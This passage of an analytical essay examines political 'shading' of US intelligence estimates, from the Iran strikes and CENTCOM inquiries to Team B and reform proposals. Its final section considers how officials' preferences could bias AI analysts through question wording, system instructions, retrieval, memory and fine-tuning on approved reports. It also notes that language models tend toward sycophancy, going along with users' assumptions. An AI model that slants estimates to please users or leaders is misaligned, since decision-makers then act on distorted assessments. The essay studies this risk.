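Gabbard's March and June statements could both be true. The Cipher Brief's *The Intelligence Behind the Strike* describes a long-standing consensus that Iran kept enriching uranium but had not decided to build a bomb. Gabbard reported on Iran's intentions in March and stressed its capabilities in June, so she could support the president without formally withdrawing anything the analysts had written.

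On 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump announced that it had "obliterated" the programme. In a preliminary, low-confidence assessment that was leaked, the DIA judged that the strikes had set Iran back by months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by citing CIA, Israeli and international reports that the strikes had "severely damaged" the programme and set it back by years, according to Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative*. Those reports still described less damage than Trump had claimed.

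The administration later removed the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Curlee attributes his removal to the assessment. In *Missing Intelligence*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, Dan Lomas and Matthew Savill write that he lost his post "apparently" more for contradicting the president than for the leak. All three writers are inferring the motive.

Later testimony partly supports the administration's view of the damage. ABC11's *Gabbard questioned on whether Iran posed 'imminent nuclear threat'* reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe told senators in March 2026 that the strikes had left Iran "unwilling and incapable" of enriching uranium to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Gabbard wrote in her testimony that Iran had made "no efforts" to rebuild its enrichment capability. That doesn't quite refute the DIA, because if Iran never tried to rebuild, nobody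 can tell how long it would have taken.

### What the agencies expected from a war with Iran

By then the United States was at war with Iran. It had begun attacking alongside Israel on 28 February 2026, and the opening strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The administration justified the war partly by claiming that Iran posed an imminent nuclear threat, which was hard to reconcile with the fact that Iran was making no effort to rebuild its nuclear programme.

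Senator Jon Ossoff asked Gabbard on 18 March whether the agencies had assessed that there was an imminent threat. She replied that the agencies had assessed that Iran still intended to rebuild its enrichment, according to the transcript in *Sen. Ossoff Presses Director of National Intelligence on Imminent Threat* (Office of Sen. Jon Ossoff). When he pressed her for a yes or no, she said that only the president could determine what counted as an imminent threat. She had also skipped parts of her prepared text because, she said, time was running long. Senator Mark Warner accused her of omitting whatever contradicted the president. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that she later acknowledged that the written version reflected the agencies' assessment.

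Gabbard had a point, since a president must decide whether a danger justifies war. But analysts are there to answer factual questions such as how soon Iran could build a weapon. ABC News reported that she also declined to tell a House member whether Iran had been weeks away from a weapon, as Trump maintained.

The evidence for the agencies' other judgements is mostly leaks, which RUSI summarises. Analysts thought Iran would need until 2035 to develop a militarily viable intercontinental missile, even if it started at once. Weeks before the war, the CIA judged that Revolutionary Guard hardliners might replace Khamenei if he died, though it treated this as one of several possibilities. American intelligence officials considered Israeli plans to topple the regime "detached from reality", and Ratcliffe reportedly called the idea of regime change "farcical". During the war, analysts consistently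 reported that the regime was not in danger.

American military planners had spent decades preparing for Iran to close the Strait of Hormuz, a vital shipping route. Hegseth said the administration had planned for this too, but according to American press reports, political leaders had played down the risk because they expected a quick victory. Trump said Iran's attacks on Gulf states were a surprise, but within days officials leaked that he had received warnings.

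The testimony about enrichment is solid, because Gabbard confirmed it under questioning from a hostile senator despite strong incentives not to. The leaks are weaker evidence. Officials who speak to reporters after a war has gone badly want people to know they predicted it, and they may not mention the forecasts they got wrong.

### Silenced or ignored?

Two former CIA officers disagree about what went wrong. Curlee argues that after the firings nobody had to order analysts to keep quiet, and that the country blundered into crises that "no one was willing to forecast". O'Neill (2026) argues in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure* that the agencies gave sound warnings and the president overrode them. He calls the problem "permission capture", in which a leader treats his power to act as permission to act and sees any warning as an obstacle.

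On the decision to attack Iran, O'Neill has the better evidence. If the leaks are even roughly right, analysts were still writing unwelcome forecasts nine months after Gabbard dismissed Collins, and the CIA's director was repeating them. Curlee's position is consistent with this, because she also lists analysis that the White House ignored. NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump* reports that she told Reuters in November 2026 that analysts "still do the work" but the president had made them irrelevant.

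Leaks are a biased sample because nobody can leak a paper that an analyst decided not to write. They show that some analysts resisted pressure, but not how many gave in.

Some evidence suggests that other analysts did bend. Two former officials and one serving official told Reuters that some analysts now avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views because they fear retaliation. They did not say which topics the analysts avoid. Five current and former officials said that none of the National Intelligence Council's assessments had focused on the Iran war. This may have less to do with fear than with a dispute between the CIA and Gabbard's office, during which the CIA stopped co-authoring the Council's assessments in 2025. The Council had also lost staff. ODNI maintains that output is close to "historic trendlines", and the CIA says that it participates fully. An intelligence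 official said that the CIA had recently resumed co-authoring some of the assessments, according to *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026).

The CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity also surveys analysts every year. Shane Harris reported in The Atlantic that the number who worry about political influence on their objectivity has risen significantly since Trump returned to office. Some wrote that they felt pressure to reach preferred conclusions. The CIA has not published the results, so Harris relied on people familiar with them, and he could not determine how many analysts responded. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* quotes the main findings.

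Because the survey is voluntary, worried analysts may be more likely to answer it, or they may be too frightened to answer. That matters less for a comparison between years if the same sort of people reply each time, but a year of firings could easily change who replies. Also, the survey measures concern about pressure, and an analyst can be very concerned and still resist.

O'Neill accepts that the agencies face growing pressure to affirm the president's beliefs, and thinks this problem exists alongside the president's disregard for warnings. Gabbard fired Collins in May, too late to change the April memo, but the firing could affect later ones. The administration also revoked clearances and referred the former CIA director John Brennan for criminal investigation over an assessment that was years old. Curlee's account may therefore describe the next war better than this one.

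### The bias that the administration says it is removing

That old assessment is central to the administration's defence. In the last days of the Obama presidency, the agencies concluded that Russia had worked to help Trump win the 2016 election. Ratcliffe had the CIA review how they reached that conclusion, and released the results in July 2025. According to Curlee, the reviewers criticised a compressed timetable, excessive limits on who could see the material, and the decision, over senior analysts' objections, to include the Steele dossier, a file of allegations about Trump. Ratcliffe blamed agency heads for creating a "politically charged environment". The assessment's principal author, now retired, denies that anyone interfered with its findings on Russia and calls the review a move to placate Trump.

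These are real procedural faults, and critics of the 2002 Iraq estimate have treated similar ones as warning signs. But analysts can reach a correct conclusion through a flawed procedure. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which has members of both parties, examined the assessment and upheld it.

The CIA also retracted or revised 19 older reports, on subjects including white-nationalist terrorism and women's reproductive health. An advisory board from outside the agencies had reviewed hundreds of reports and judged these 19 not objective enough, according to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*. The CIA published redacted versions of three, and several former officials who read those questioned the agency's reasons.

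Critics suspected analysts of acting on their own politics before this administration. The Middle East Forum's *The Intelligence Community Fails on Iran* alleges that in 2007 the National Intelligence Council reported a halt to Iran's weapons programme by changing a definition, to stop President Bush from pursuing a policy it opposed. This would be politicization in Warner's wider sense, though here too the motive is inferred. Tompkins, who takes no side in the recent disputes, points out that over fifteen years the agencies' annual threat assessments gave climate change and immigration more or less prominence depending on what readers would welcome. He calls this observation oversimplified and anecdotal, but it suggests that analysts were adjusting to their audience long before 2025.

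It is therefore reasonable to think that some bias existed, but the administration has not shown any in the Tren de Aragua assessment. Gabbard complained that the leakers had left out the FBI's view, but the newspapers had reported it, and the Council had explained at length why other agencies doubted the FBI's sources. Betts concludes in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* that abuses by Trump's side far outweigh lapses of neutrality by intelligence staff. He also expects that neither side will persuade the other.

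Officials can also bypass analysts who will not give them the answer they want. In July 2026 Trump alleged in a televised address that China had interfered in the 2020 election, although the agencies had jointly concluded that Beijing did not intend to. A White House task force released raw reports to support him. Curlee notes that one three-page CIA paper in the release had no date, serial number or named office, so readers could not tell who vouched for it.

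### Do estimates decide wars?

An invented example shows when shading matters. A leader values a successful attack at +4, a failed attack at −6 and no attack at 0. If p is the chance of success, attacking is worth

4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6

on average. This is positive only when p is above 60%, so he attacks only above that threshold.

Suppose he believes whatever his analysts tell him, and they shade every figure up by ten points. The shading changes his decision only when their honest figure is between 50% and 60%. If it is 55%, for example, he hears 65% and launches an attack that is worth −0.5 on average. If it is 30%, he hears 40% and still does not attack. If it is 75%, he attacks with or without the shading.

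Heavier shading changes more decisions, and the mistakes are worse. Shading of 30 points turns an honest 35% into 65%, and he launches an attack worth −2.5. If every honest figure is equally likely, shading by a fraction s changes the decision with probability s, and each changed decision loses 10 × s/2 on average. The expected loss is therefore 5s², so tripling the shading from 10 points to 30 raises the loss ninefold, from 0.05 to 0.45.

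Most leaders also consult their own instincts. Suppose this leader privately feels 90% sure of success and takes a weighted average of that feeling and the estimate. The honest estimate is 25%, and the shaded one is 35%.

| Weight he gives the estimate | His belief after the honest 25% | His belief after the shaded 35% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25%, no attack | 35%, no attack |
| Half | 57.5%, no attack | 62.5%, attack |
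| A quarter | about 74%, attack | about 76%, attack |

Shading the estimate causes a war only when the leader gives the estimate half the weight. If he relies on his analysts completely, even the shaded figure is too low to persuade him to attack. If he gives their estimate a quarter of the weight, he attacks whatever they write, because an estimate of zero would still leave him 67.5% sure.

If O'Neill is right, Trump's decision on Iran fits the bottom row. O'Neill (2025) reported that after the 2025 strikes, Vice President J.D. Vance said he trusted Trump's "instincts" as much as the intelligence. According to RUSI, the nearly bloodless capture of Maduro in January 2026 had also inflated Trump's expectations. Nobody outside the White House can measure how much weight he gave the analysts, and RUSI warns that tracing a policy to a particular piece of intelligence is often futile.

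Intelligence did affect when the war began. The CIA had pinpointed Khamenei's location, which RUSI calls decisive in the choice to strike immediately. The president acted on that intelligence but apparently discounted the agencies' view of what would follow Khamenei's death.

A leader who has decided to attack still has to prepare, and estimates can help with that. RUSI argues that a government expecting wide retaliation would probably have moved more missile interceptors to the Gulf states beforehand. If it had expected trouble in the Strait of Hormuz, it might have attacked the Revolutionary Guard's small boats before Iran's conventional warships.

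## How can shading be detected and prevented?

Investigators rarely find a written order to change an estimate, so they usually have to infer shading from edits, errors and complaints. These nearly always have a possible innocent explanation. Between 2015 and 2017, a congressional task force and the Pentagon's inspector general looked for shading at US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, and came to different conclusions.

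### What investigators can look for

The most direct way to detect shading is to compare drafts. If a judgement moves towards what leaders want and nobody has added any evidence in between, something else must have moved it. Adams did this in 1967, when he tracked the falling count of enemy service troops through successive drafts. But a first draft can be wrong, and an editor may have had a good reason to change it. Comparing drafts also can't detect shading that an analyst did before she wrote her judgement down.

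Investigators can also check whether managers demand more proof for unwelcome reports. Suppose analysts have ten accurate reports of an ally's successes and ten of its failures, and five of each have a second source. A manager who publishes every success but insists on a second source for failures will publish ten successes and five failures. Every published report is true, but the ally seems to succeed two-thirds of the time rather than half. To detect this, investigators need the rejected reports as well as the published ones, and they need to compare how managers treated welcome and unwelcome reports with equally good sources.

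Once the truth is known, the direction of analysts' errors is useful evidence of shading. If errors were independent and equally likely to fall on either side, eight errors would all favour the policy about once in 256 times. But analysts' errors are seldom independent, so a one-sided set doesn't prove shading. A single informant, Curveball, skewed a whole set of judgements about Iraq's biological weapons plants in the same direction, and he began talking well before anyone was promoting a war.

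Another approach is to compare analysts who work for the people running a policy with analysts elsewhere, or papers written for powerful readers with papers those readers will never see. A difference in their conclusions suggests shading, though the analysts closer to the policy may know more. If everyone knows what the president wants, both groups may shade their conclusions, and the comparison may show no difference.

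Surveys of analysts can detect pressure that left no written record. But they measure what analysts believe, so some reports of pressure may reflect resentment of heavy editing, and they miss analysts who shade their judgments without noticing. The percentage who report pressure therefore means little on its own, but a large difference between agencies is harder to dismiss.

### The Central Command case

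In August 2014 the United States began bombing the Islamic State in Iraq. Central Command ran the campaign, and its own intelligence staff had to assess how well it was going, including how well the Iraqi forces that American troops were training could fight. The situation was similar in 1963, when McCone asked the officials who ran the Vietnam programmes to correct an estimate of those programmes.

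On 28 May 2015 an analyst complained to the DIA's inspector general that intelligence leaders at Central Command were imposing a "false narrative" of Iraqi success through many daily changes, large and small. A second analyst made similar charges against the director of intelligence, Major General Steven Grove, and his deputy, Gregory Ryckman. Grove and Ryckman denied the charges, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017).

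The House Joint Task Force (2016) reported first. Its three members were Republicans examining a Democratic administration's war. They interviewed ten people, with Pentagon officials in the room, and spoke to the first complainant by telephone. Four more analysts declined to talk. The Pentagon supplied only some of the documents the task force asked for.

The task force compared papers on four campaigns in Iraq and found that Central Command was consistently more optimistic than the other agencies. Papers for the command's senior leaders were also generally more positive than similar papers that its commander, General Lloyd Austin, was unlikely to see. Intelligence leaders often changed analysts' text based on reports from units in the field, and no interviewee gave an example of such a change making the text more pessimistic.

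Some of the task force's most striking examples are weaker evidence. In spring 2015 an official announced that the Islamic State was losing ground, and a week later it captured the city of Ramadi. But this was a public statement, and interviewees said such statements did not necessarily reflect the intelligence.

The inspector general had much better access, with 120 witnesses and a search of more than 17 million documents and files. He found no falsified intelligence and no "systematic or intentional distortion". His staff also compared drafts for a random sample of papers, which is rare in this field. They drew 140 of the 1,301 papers issued between May 2014 and September 2015, and found both a first and a final version of 137. Edits had changed the tone of 32 of those.

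| | Flattered the campaign | Did the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Single edits about the Islamic State | 30 | 15 |
| Single edits about Iraqi forces | 7 | 8 |
| Whole papers, tone on the Islamic State | 5 | 9 |
| Whole papers, tone on Iraqi forces | 8 | 6 |

The inspector general judged that the 30–15 split could be due to chance but that the 9–5 split, which went against the allegation, was statistically significant. A simple calculation gives the opposite ranking. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 30–15 would occur about 4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 9–5 about 42%. The official figures also account for how common each type of paper was, and edits within one paper are not independent, so these percentages can't replace them. But because the result depends so much on the method, it is weak evidence for either side.

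The staff also ignored added paragraphs, because they could not tell whether these contained new intelligence. They could establish the reason for an edit in only one of the 32 papers. The inspector general separately concluded that some analysts had begun to "self-censor" by not submitting assessments they thought their leaders would dislike. A paper that an analyst had shaded in advance would need no editing, so this test would not detect the shading.

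The inspector general partly agreed with the complainants about the burden of proof. Grove preferred intelligence that merited high confidence, and this sometimes kept unconfirmed reports out of papers that could have included them with a caveat. Ryckman wrote on one slide that analysts should "NEVER" comment on certain Iraqi actions without confirmation from the forward headquarters, then relaxed this to "VERY SELDOM". The rule applied to good and bad news alike, but in practice an analyst who thought Iraqi troops were failing needed agreement from the headquarters running the effort to help them.

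Some of the editors' wording changes look bad, such as "flee" to "leave" and "slow progress" to "deliberate progress". Witnesses who defended the editors said the changes were meant to make the language less emotional and to use standard military terms. The inspector general found no edit that distorted a paper's overall assessment.

Of the officials from other agencies who testified, several thought Central Command was somewhat more optimistic than they were, but none called its work systematically distorted. One senior intelligence official deployed with the campaign said most of Central Command's assessments were feasible but probably at the "most aspirational side of the spectrum". The inspector general treated this as an ordinary difference of opinion. But repeatedly choosing the hopeful end of a reasonable range, as with Pillar's sliding lever, moves estimates further than the evidence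 warrants, even if each choice is defensible. Some of Central Command's greater optimism may have been justified, since it said it had field reports that the DIA did not see.

In a 2015 survey by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), 45 of 119 respondents at Central Command believed someone had tried to distort or suppress analysis. According to the House Joint Task Force, the results were significantly worse than at other agencies and commands. The Department of Defense Inspector General attributed much of the distrust to poor communication, because senior staff often edited papers at night, after the analysts had left, and seldom explained the changes. That could account for the analysts' suspicions, but it does not explain why some outsiders, whose drafts nobody at Central Command was rewriting, noticed the same optimism.

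The two investigations differed mainly in what they were looking for. The task force examined whether the papers leaned towards optimism, while the inspector general focused more on whether leaders had distorted them intentionally or systematically. Based on the evidence from both, Central Command's papers probably leaned towards optimism, mostly because its leaders trusted field reports too much. Nobody has shown that the leaders intended to mislead.

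### Distance or closeness?

Sherman Kent, a historian who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, argued that analysts must keep some distance from policymakers to stay objective. Robert Gates later warned that policymakers will not read analysis detached from the questions they face. Kent also wanted analysts to be close enough to get guidance, so he and Gates differed mainly over whether losing objectivity or being ignored was the worse danger. Curlee, who has worked on both the analytic and policy sides, thinks good analysis needs some distance and some closeness.

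Tetlock's experiments give some support to Kent's argument for distance, because people thought in more complex ways when they did not know their listener's views. But distance helps only if it hides those views, and it could not hide them before the Iraq war, when the president was stating his on television. Distance also failed to protect Kent's own office, which wrote the Vietnam draft that McCone sent back in 1963.

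Gates's approach has an equally awkward history, because when he edited drafts closely in the 1980s, some of his analysts began trying to predict what he would accept. Analysts need to know what decision a policymaker faces, but not which answer he hopes for. It is difficult to tell them only the first when the wording of the question reveals the answer he wants, as it did with Tren de Aragua.

### The rules since 2004

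After the attacks of 11 September and the mistakes about Iraq, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. It created the post of Director of National Intelligence and required analysis to be objective, timely and based on all available sources. It also required the director to name someone, usually called the ombudsman, to whom analysts could take complaints of politicization. The CIA already had its own ombudsman.

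Intelligence Community Directive 203 turned these aims into standards that require analysts to describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, and explain any change from an earlier judgement. Since 2015 the directive has also assigned numerical ranges to probability terms, so that "likely" means 55% to 80%. These ranges make large shifts easier to see, but an analyst could still move a judgement from 60% to 78% without changing the word.

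All of these rules except this scale were already in force when the dispute at Central Command began in 2014, and both sides appealed to them. Ryckman defended his edits as good tradecraft, the profession's term for its methods and standards. The first complainant said the leaders used tradecraft to challenge judgements "with a bias towards a pre-cooked outcome". The same edit could fit either description, because demanding better sourcing is proper if managers do it evenly but is otherwise a form of pressure.

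The ombudsman seems to have made little difference. The inspector general recommended that the DIA explain to new analysts what its ombudsman did, which suggests that many did not know. The survey revealed the problem, but the task force found that none of the responsible agencies took demonstrable steps to improve the climate after receiving the results in December 2015.

The directive also protects dissent by letting analysts record minority views. This helps only readers who see the dissent, and the public version of the Iraq estimate hid which agencies had dissented. Central Command's leaders arranged for Grove, the director of intelligence, to be told whenever their analysts wanted to dissent formally from another agency's paper. This may have been reasonable, since such a dissent is made on behalf of the whole command, but it meant that an analyst could not object without Grove knowing.

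### Team B and the choice of rivals

A second group of analysts working from the same evidence could expose shading by the first. The best-known attempt at this is the Team B exercise of 1976. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, had asked for a rival estimate of Soviet forces. CIA director William Colby refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

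Three outside panels took part. The most influential, on Soviet aims, was led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes and included Daniel Graham, who had defended the 300,000 ceiling on enemy numbers in Vietnam. The panel acknowledged in its report that the organisers had picked people known to take a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. There was no panel of people with a milder view.

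Pipes's panel, known as Team B, accused the CIA of underestimating Moscow's drive for superiority. Some of its reasoning would have been very hard to disprove. For example, when it found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a new way of detecting submarines, it suggested that they might have deployed one already. The official estimate that followed was more pessimistic about Soviet aims than earlier ones, though how much Team B contributed to this is disputed.

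Competition between teams of analysts can expose weak assumptions, and the CIA had made some about Soviet forces, but whoever picks the rival team can also determine the result. Suppose the official analysts estimate 50 missiles and a leader invites a rival team known to favour 80. A reader who splits the difference gets 65. If the leader had also invited a team that favoured 20, the average would be 50. The official analysts can also see who was invited and infer which answer the leader would welcome.

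### Do structured techniques work?

American agencies also train analysts in structured techniques, which are set procedures for weighing evidence. In one, analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists every plausible explanation, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Applied to Iraq's aluminium tubes, this technique would have shown that Baghdad's claim to be making rockets was useless as evidence, because Iraq would have said the same thing if it was hiding centrifuges.

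Experimental results for the technique are discouraging. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) found that it reduced people's tendency to favour their first theory, but only among participants with no professional experience of analysis. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that analysts who had just learned the technique were slightly less accurate than untrained colleagues. In the same study, adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

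Neither experiment put analysts under pressure to please anyone, so neither tests whether the technique prevents shading. It could help a little, because a reviewer can challenge each mark in the grid, but an analyst who wants a particular answer can shade the marks too. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions but preserves any that everyone shares. If ten analysts each raise their estimates by ten points to please the same leader, the average also rises by ten points.

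Tompkins thinks Directive 203 and its techniques are well suited to unconscious bias but were never enough against deliberate political bias. The experiments suggest he may overestimate how well they work against unconscious bias.

### Objectivity as a pretext

A rule against political bias gives power to whoever decides what counts as bias. When the CIA withdrew or revised 19 reports in February 2026, it said they "failed to be independent of political consideration", which is nearly the wording of Directive 203 (CIA, 2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked out the reports. The same board, then under a slightly different name, had asked for Team B fifty years earlier.

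The three reports the CIA released were about LGBT activists in the Middle East, women in violent white extremist movements, and contraception during the Covid pandemic. They date from the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations (Lyngaas 2026, *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards for political bias*). The board was therefore not simply targeting Democratic presidents. A former reviewer of the president's daily intelligence briefing argued in The Contrarian that the reports reflected the policy priorities of their time and had no fundamental flaws in tradecraft.

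If that is right, the board was objecting to the choice of subjects. Policymakers are entitled to make that choice, and every administration gives the agencies a list of priorities. A standard that treats the choice as bias would let each new government withdraw much of what its predecessor had asked for.

Here too, the test for double standards is whether the board also rejected any poor reports that suited the administration. Outsiders cannot check this because officials have not identified the other 16 reports, according to The Signal's *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias* (2026). Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, praised the CIA for correcting the record.

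Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, replied that intelligence professionals should make such judgements, not political appointees (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026)). The CIA (2025) used career staff for its 2025 review of the assessment of Russian interference. But professionals are not automatically neutral, since the people accused at Central Command were senior intelligence professionals.

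### Two sets of proposals

Tompkins suggests that analysts publish the evidence for and against every competing hypothesis, even when one is clearly ahead, and document why they set weak sources aside. He would also have them publish small judgements separately, so that a paper on Iraq's tubes would not depend on a verdict about its whole nuclear programme. When a conclusion is too unwelcome to publish, analysts could list the signs that would point to each answer and let readers check them against later reports.

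Some of Tompkins's ideas come close to the problem he is trying to solve. An analyst who thinks one explanation is far more likely, but sets out all of them without saying so, has softened her judgement to get it past a hostile reader. Tompkins admits that this approach may look like a cop-out and that the results will be "suboptimal". Small judgements can also be politically charged, as the one about the tubes was. The list of signs seems to me his best idea, provided analysts publish it before the evidence comes in. That would make it harder for them and their readers to change the standard of proof later.

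He also says that if a superior orders analysts to write something they think is wrong, they should either refuse openly and accept the consequences, or comply. He rules out leaking or slanting the analysis the other way, because both would add to the politicization.

Curlee would instead have Congress write the analytic standards into statute. A director who withdrew or substantially revised a report would have to give the intelligence committees written reasons and preserve any dissents. A director could still use objectivity as a pretext, but he would have to defend that claim to people who could read the report. The law would also require written notice to Congress when anyone removed the National Intelligence Council's chair, and the ombudsman would send Congress an independent review of the decision.

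The ombudsman currently works inside ODNI, so a complaint may go up the same chain of command that applied the pressure. Curlee proposes giving the ombudsman a direct line to Congress and an inspector general's legal protections. Those protections did not stop President Trump from dismissing more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. Curlee accepts that there is reason to doubt whether any reform could restrain an administration willing to bend the law.

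Curlee's proposal on security clearances might do more to reduce shading that nobody orders. Officials who lose a clearance can already appeal to a panel, but the head of the agency can ignore its findings. Curlee would make the findings binding and ban mass revocations of former officials' clearances. Analysts would still know what the president wanted to hear, but they would have less to fear from writing something else.

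## Where can a leader's preference reach an AI analyst?

Although a language model has no security clearance to lose, a leader's preference can still enter its estimates when people word its questions, write its instructions, decide what it can search or pick which of its drafts to keep.

### What agencies use language models for

*CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the CIA will build AI "coworkers" into the software its analysts use. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, said on 9 April 2026, but it will help them draft key judgments, edit for clarity and check drafts against tradecraft standards. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) within a decade.

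Drafting key judgments is hard to separate from thinking, because the drafter decides how certain they sound, as the 2002 estimate on Iraq showed.

Ellis also revealed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much people contributed. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report with no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* cites Politico for the description "fully autonomous". The event's host, the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), called it "AI-assisted" in *AI+Intelligence Summit*. None of these accounts gives the report's subject or identifies who chose it.

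The CIA's OSIRIS platform already summarises publicly available material and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. Some AI-generated products, apparently based on satellite and video imagery, reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. In the armed forces, according to SCSP, technical experts work directly with operational commands to install tools such as ChatDIA and adapt the code to the commander's needs. Those needs may be entirely practical, but a commander's preferences could also influence the changes, and the leaders accused of shading intelligence at Central Command worked for a commander who was running a war.

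In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, CIA director Ratcliffe (2026) promised to take "smart risks" with AI rather than wait for a risk-free approach. Like Ellis, he said people would still make the important choices. Their involvement gives some protection against a machine's mistakes, but they will know what their leaders want.

### What goes into the prompt

The CIA has published little about how its tools work, but an invented example can show how such a system usually operates. Suppose a government has bombed a militia for six months and told the public that the campaign is succeeding. An official asks an analyst, "How far have the strikes weakened the militia?" and she types his question into her agency's AI system.

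The question assumes that the strikes have weakened the militia. Language models tend to go along with their users' assumptions (sycophancy), so the draft may list the damage without addressing whether the militia has replaced its losses.

Martin's *AI and Expertise*, published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as something decision-makers delegate because they cannot observe the world for themselves. With an AI analyst, the work is delegated twice, from the official to the human analyst and from the analyst to the model. The official's wording is a mild form of top-down pressure. The analyst may then change the framing in bottom-up anticipation of what the official hopes to hear, for example by typing "Summarise the evidence that the strikes are working". The system can save the exact words of both people, which usually can't be recovered from a spoken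 conversation.

The agency also gives the model standing instructions, often called a system prompt, which apply to every user. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies they could ask suppliers about these instructions, including any that customers can add to the developer's own.

An instruction can tilt estimates without mentioning a policy. "Do not report militia successes unless two sources confirm them" will make every draft too hopeful if the agency has no matching rule for militia losses, even though it looks like good practice. When Ryckman demanded confirmation at Central Command, his analysts could argue with him or forget to ask for it. Software would apply such a rule to every request from every analyst, without anyone having to repeat it.

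Pressure through the instructions is top-down and should leave the best record of any entry point, because the agency can keep a dated copy of each version. Investigators would then have the written order they rarely find, but they would still have to decide whether its author meant to raise standards or slant the results.

Some AI systems also keep notes on a user's past conversations and add them to later prompts. If an analyst has spent weeks preparing briefings on the campaign's success, or has complained about gloomy drafts, the model may write to suit her. This resembles bottom-up anticipation, since nobody has asked for a particular answer. Two analysts could type the same question and get different estimates without knowing why. To explain the difference, an investigator would need the notes as they stood that day, and the system may have since rewritten them. The published accounts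 of Ellis's speech do not mention whether the CIA's tools will have this kind of memory.

### What the model can search

An agency's archive is too large to fit into a prompt, so software searches it and adds only the passages that seem most relevant. The software often ranks passages by how closely their meaning matches the question. Suppose the archive holds 100 recent reports on the militia. Thirty describe damage from the strikes, and 70 describe recruitment, new weapons and fresh attacks. If the software adds the ten reports that best match a question about how far the strikes have weakened the militia, all ten may come from the 30. Even a faithful summary of those ten reports could then mislead the official.

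Repeated questions about al-Qaida created this kind of imbalance before the Iraq war, but with an AI analyst a single question could be enough. This can happen without anyone intending it, but an official who words the question to get that result is applying indirect pressure.

People also decide what the archive contains. Ratcliffe said the CIA was working quickly to standardise its data and connect its separate collections, which will affect what its software can find. If officials left out the reports of an agency that disagreed with them, that would be cherry-picking, or direct manipulation if a superior ordered the omission to change the model's conclusion.

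A former intelligence officer warned in The Contrarian that the CIA's retraction of reports in February 2026 could teach analysts which conclusions were acceptable. The retractions could also affect an AI analyst if the CIA removed the reports from the files the AI searches, but the agency has not said whether it did so.

A system can log the passages it adds to each prompt. An investigator could use that log to see what the model received, but not what was missing from the archive. To make those gaps traceable, the agency would also have to keep a dated list of everything the software could search.

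### Training on approved reports

An agency can fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of the work it should produce. Finished reports are an obvious choice because managers have already approved them. But if those managers questioned unwelcome drafts more harshly than welcome ones, the approved reports will reflect their preferences. The model could learn this bias along with the good analysis, because nothing in the examples separates the two.

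The shading could grow with each new model. In the earlier example, the original estimate is 50 enemy brigades, leaders want 30, and each of four reviewers closes a tenth of the remaining gap. Suppose the agency trains a model on many such cases, pairing the original evidence with the approved figure, and the model learns the pattern perfectly. The same reviewers then edit the model's drafts, and the agency trains the next model on the edited versions.

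| Who writes the first draft | What the evidence supports | First draft | After four reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst who does not shade | 50 | 50 | 43.1 |
| A model trained on the approved figures above | 50 | 43.1 | 38.6 |
| A second model, trained on the first model's edited drafts | 50 | 38.6 | 35.6 |

The reviewers behave the same way each time, and nobody orders a lower figure. If a new government with no preference then took office and the reviewers stopped shading, the second model would still write 38.6, so a leader's preference could continue to affect estimates after the leader has left office.

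No intelligence agency appears to have published a test of this argument, and the real effect could be much smaller than in the table. Many edits correct mistakes, and the model would learn from those too. If the agency trained it on finished reports without the underlying evidence, it might learn a confident tone without learning to consistently understate enemy numbers. An archive that covers several governments may also contain preferences that partly cancel out.

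The same problem could affect a model that checks drafts, which is one of the jobs Ellis has in mind. A checker trained on managers' old comments might learn to apply a higher standard of proof to bad news. A manager could then present the checker's comments as a neutral application of tradecraft standards.

Fine-tuning resembles bottom-up anticipation, since the model reproduces what past managers liked without being told to. It is also the hardest entry point to inspect. An agency can keep a list of the reports it used for fine-tuning, but it cannot read a preference directly from the billions of numbers that make up a model. The list would also contain only approved reports, leaving out the rejected drafts that might reveal a double standard.

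### Choosing a supplier

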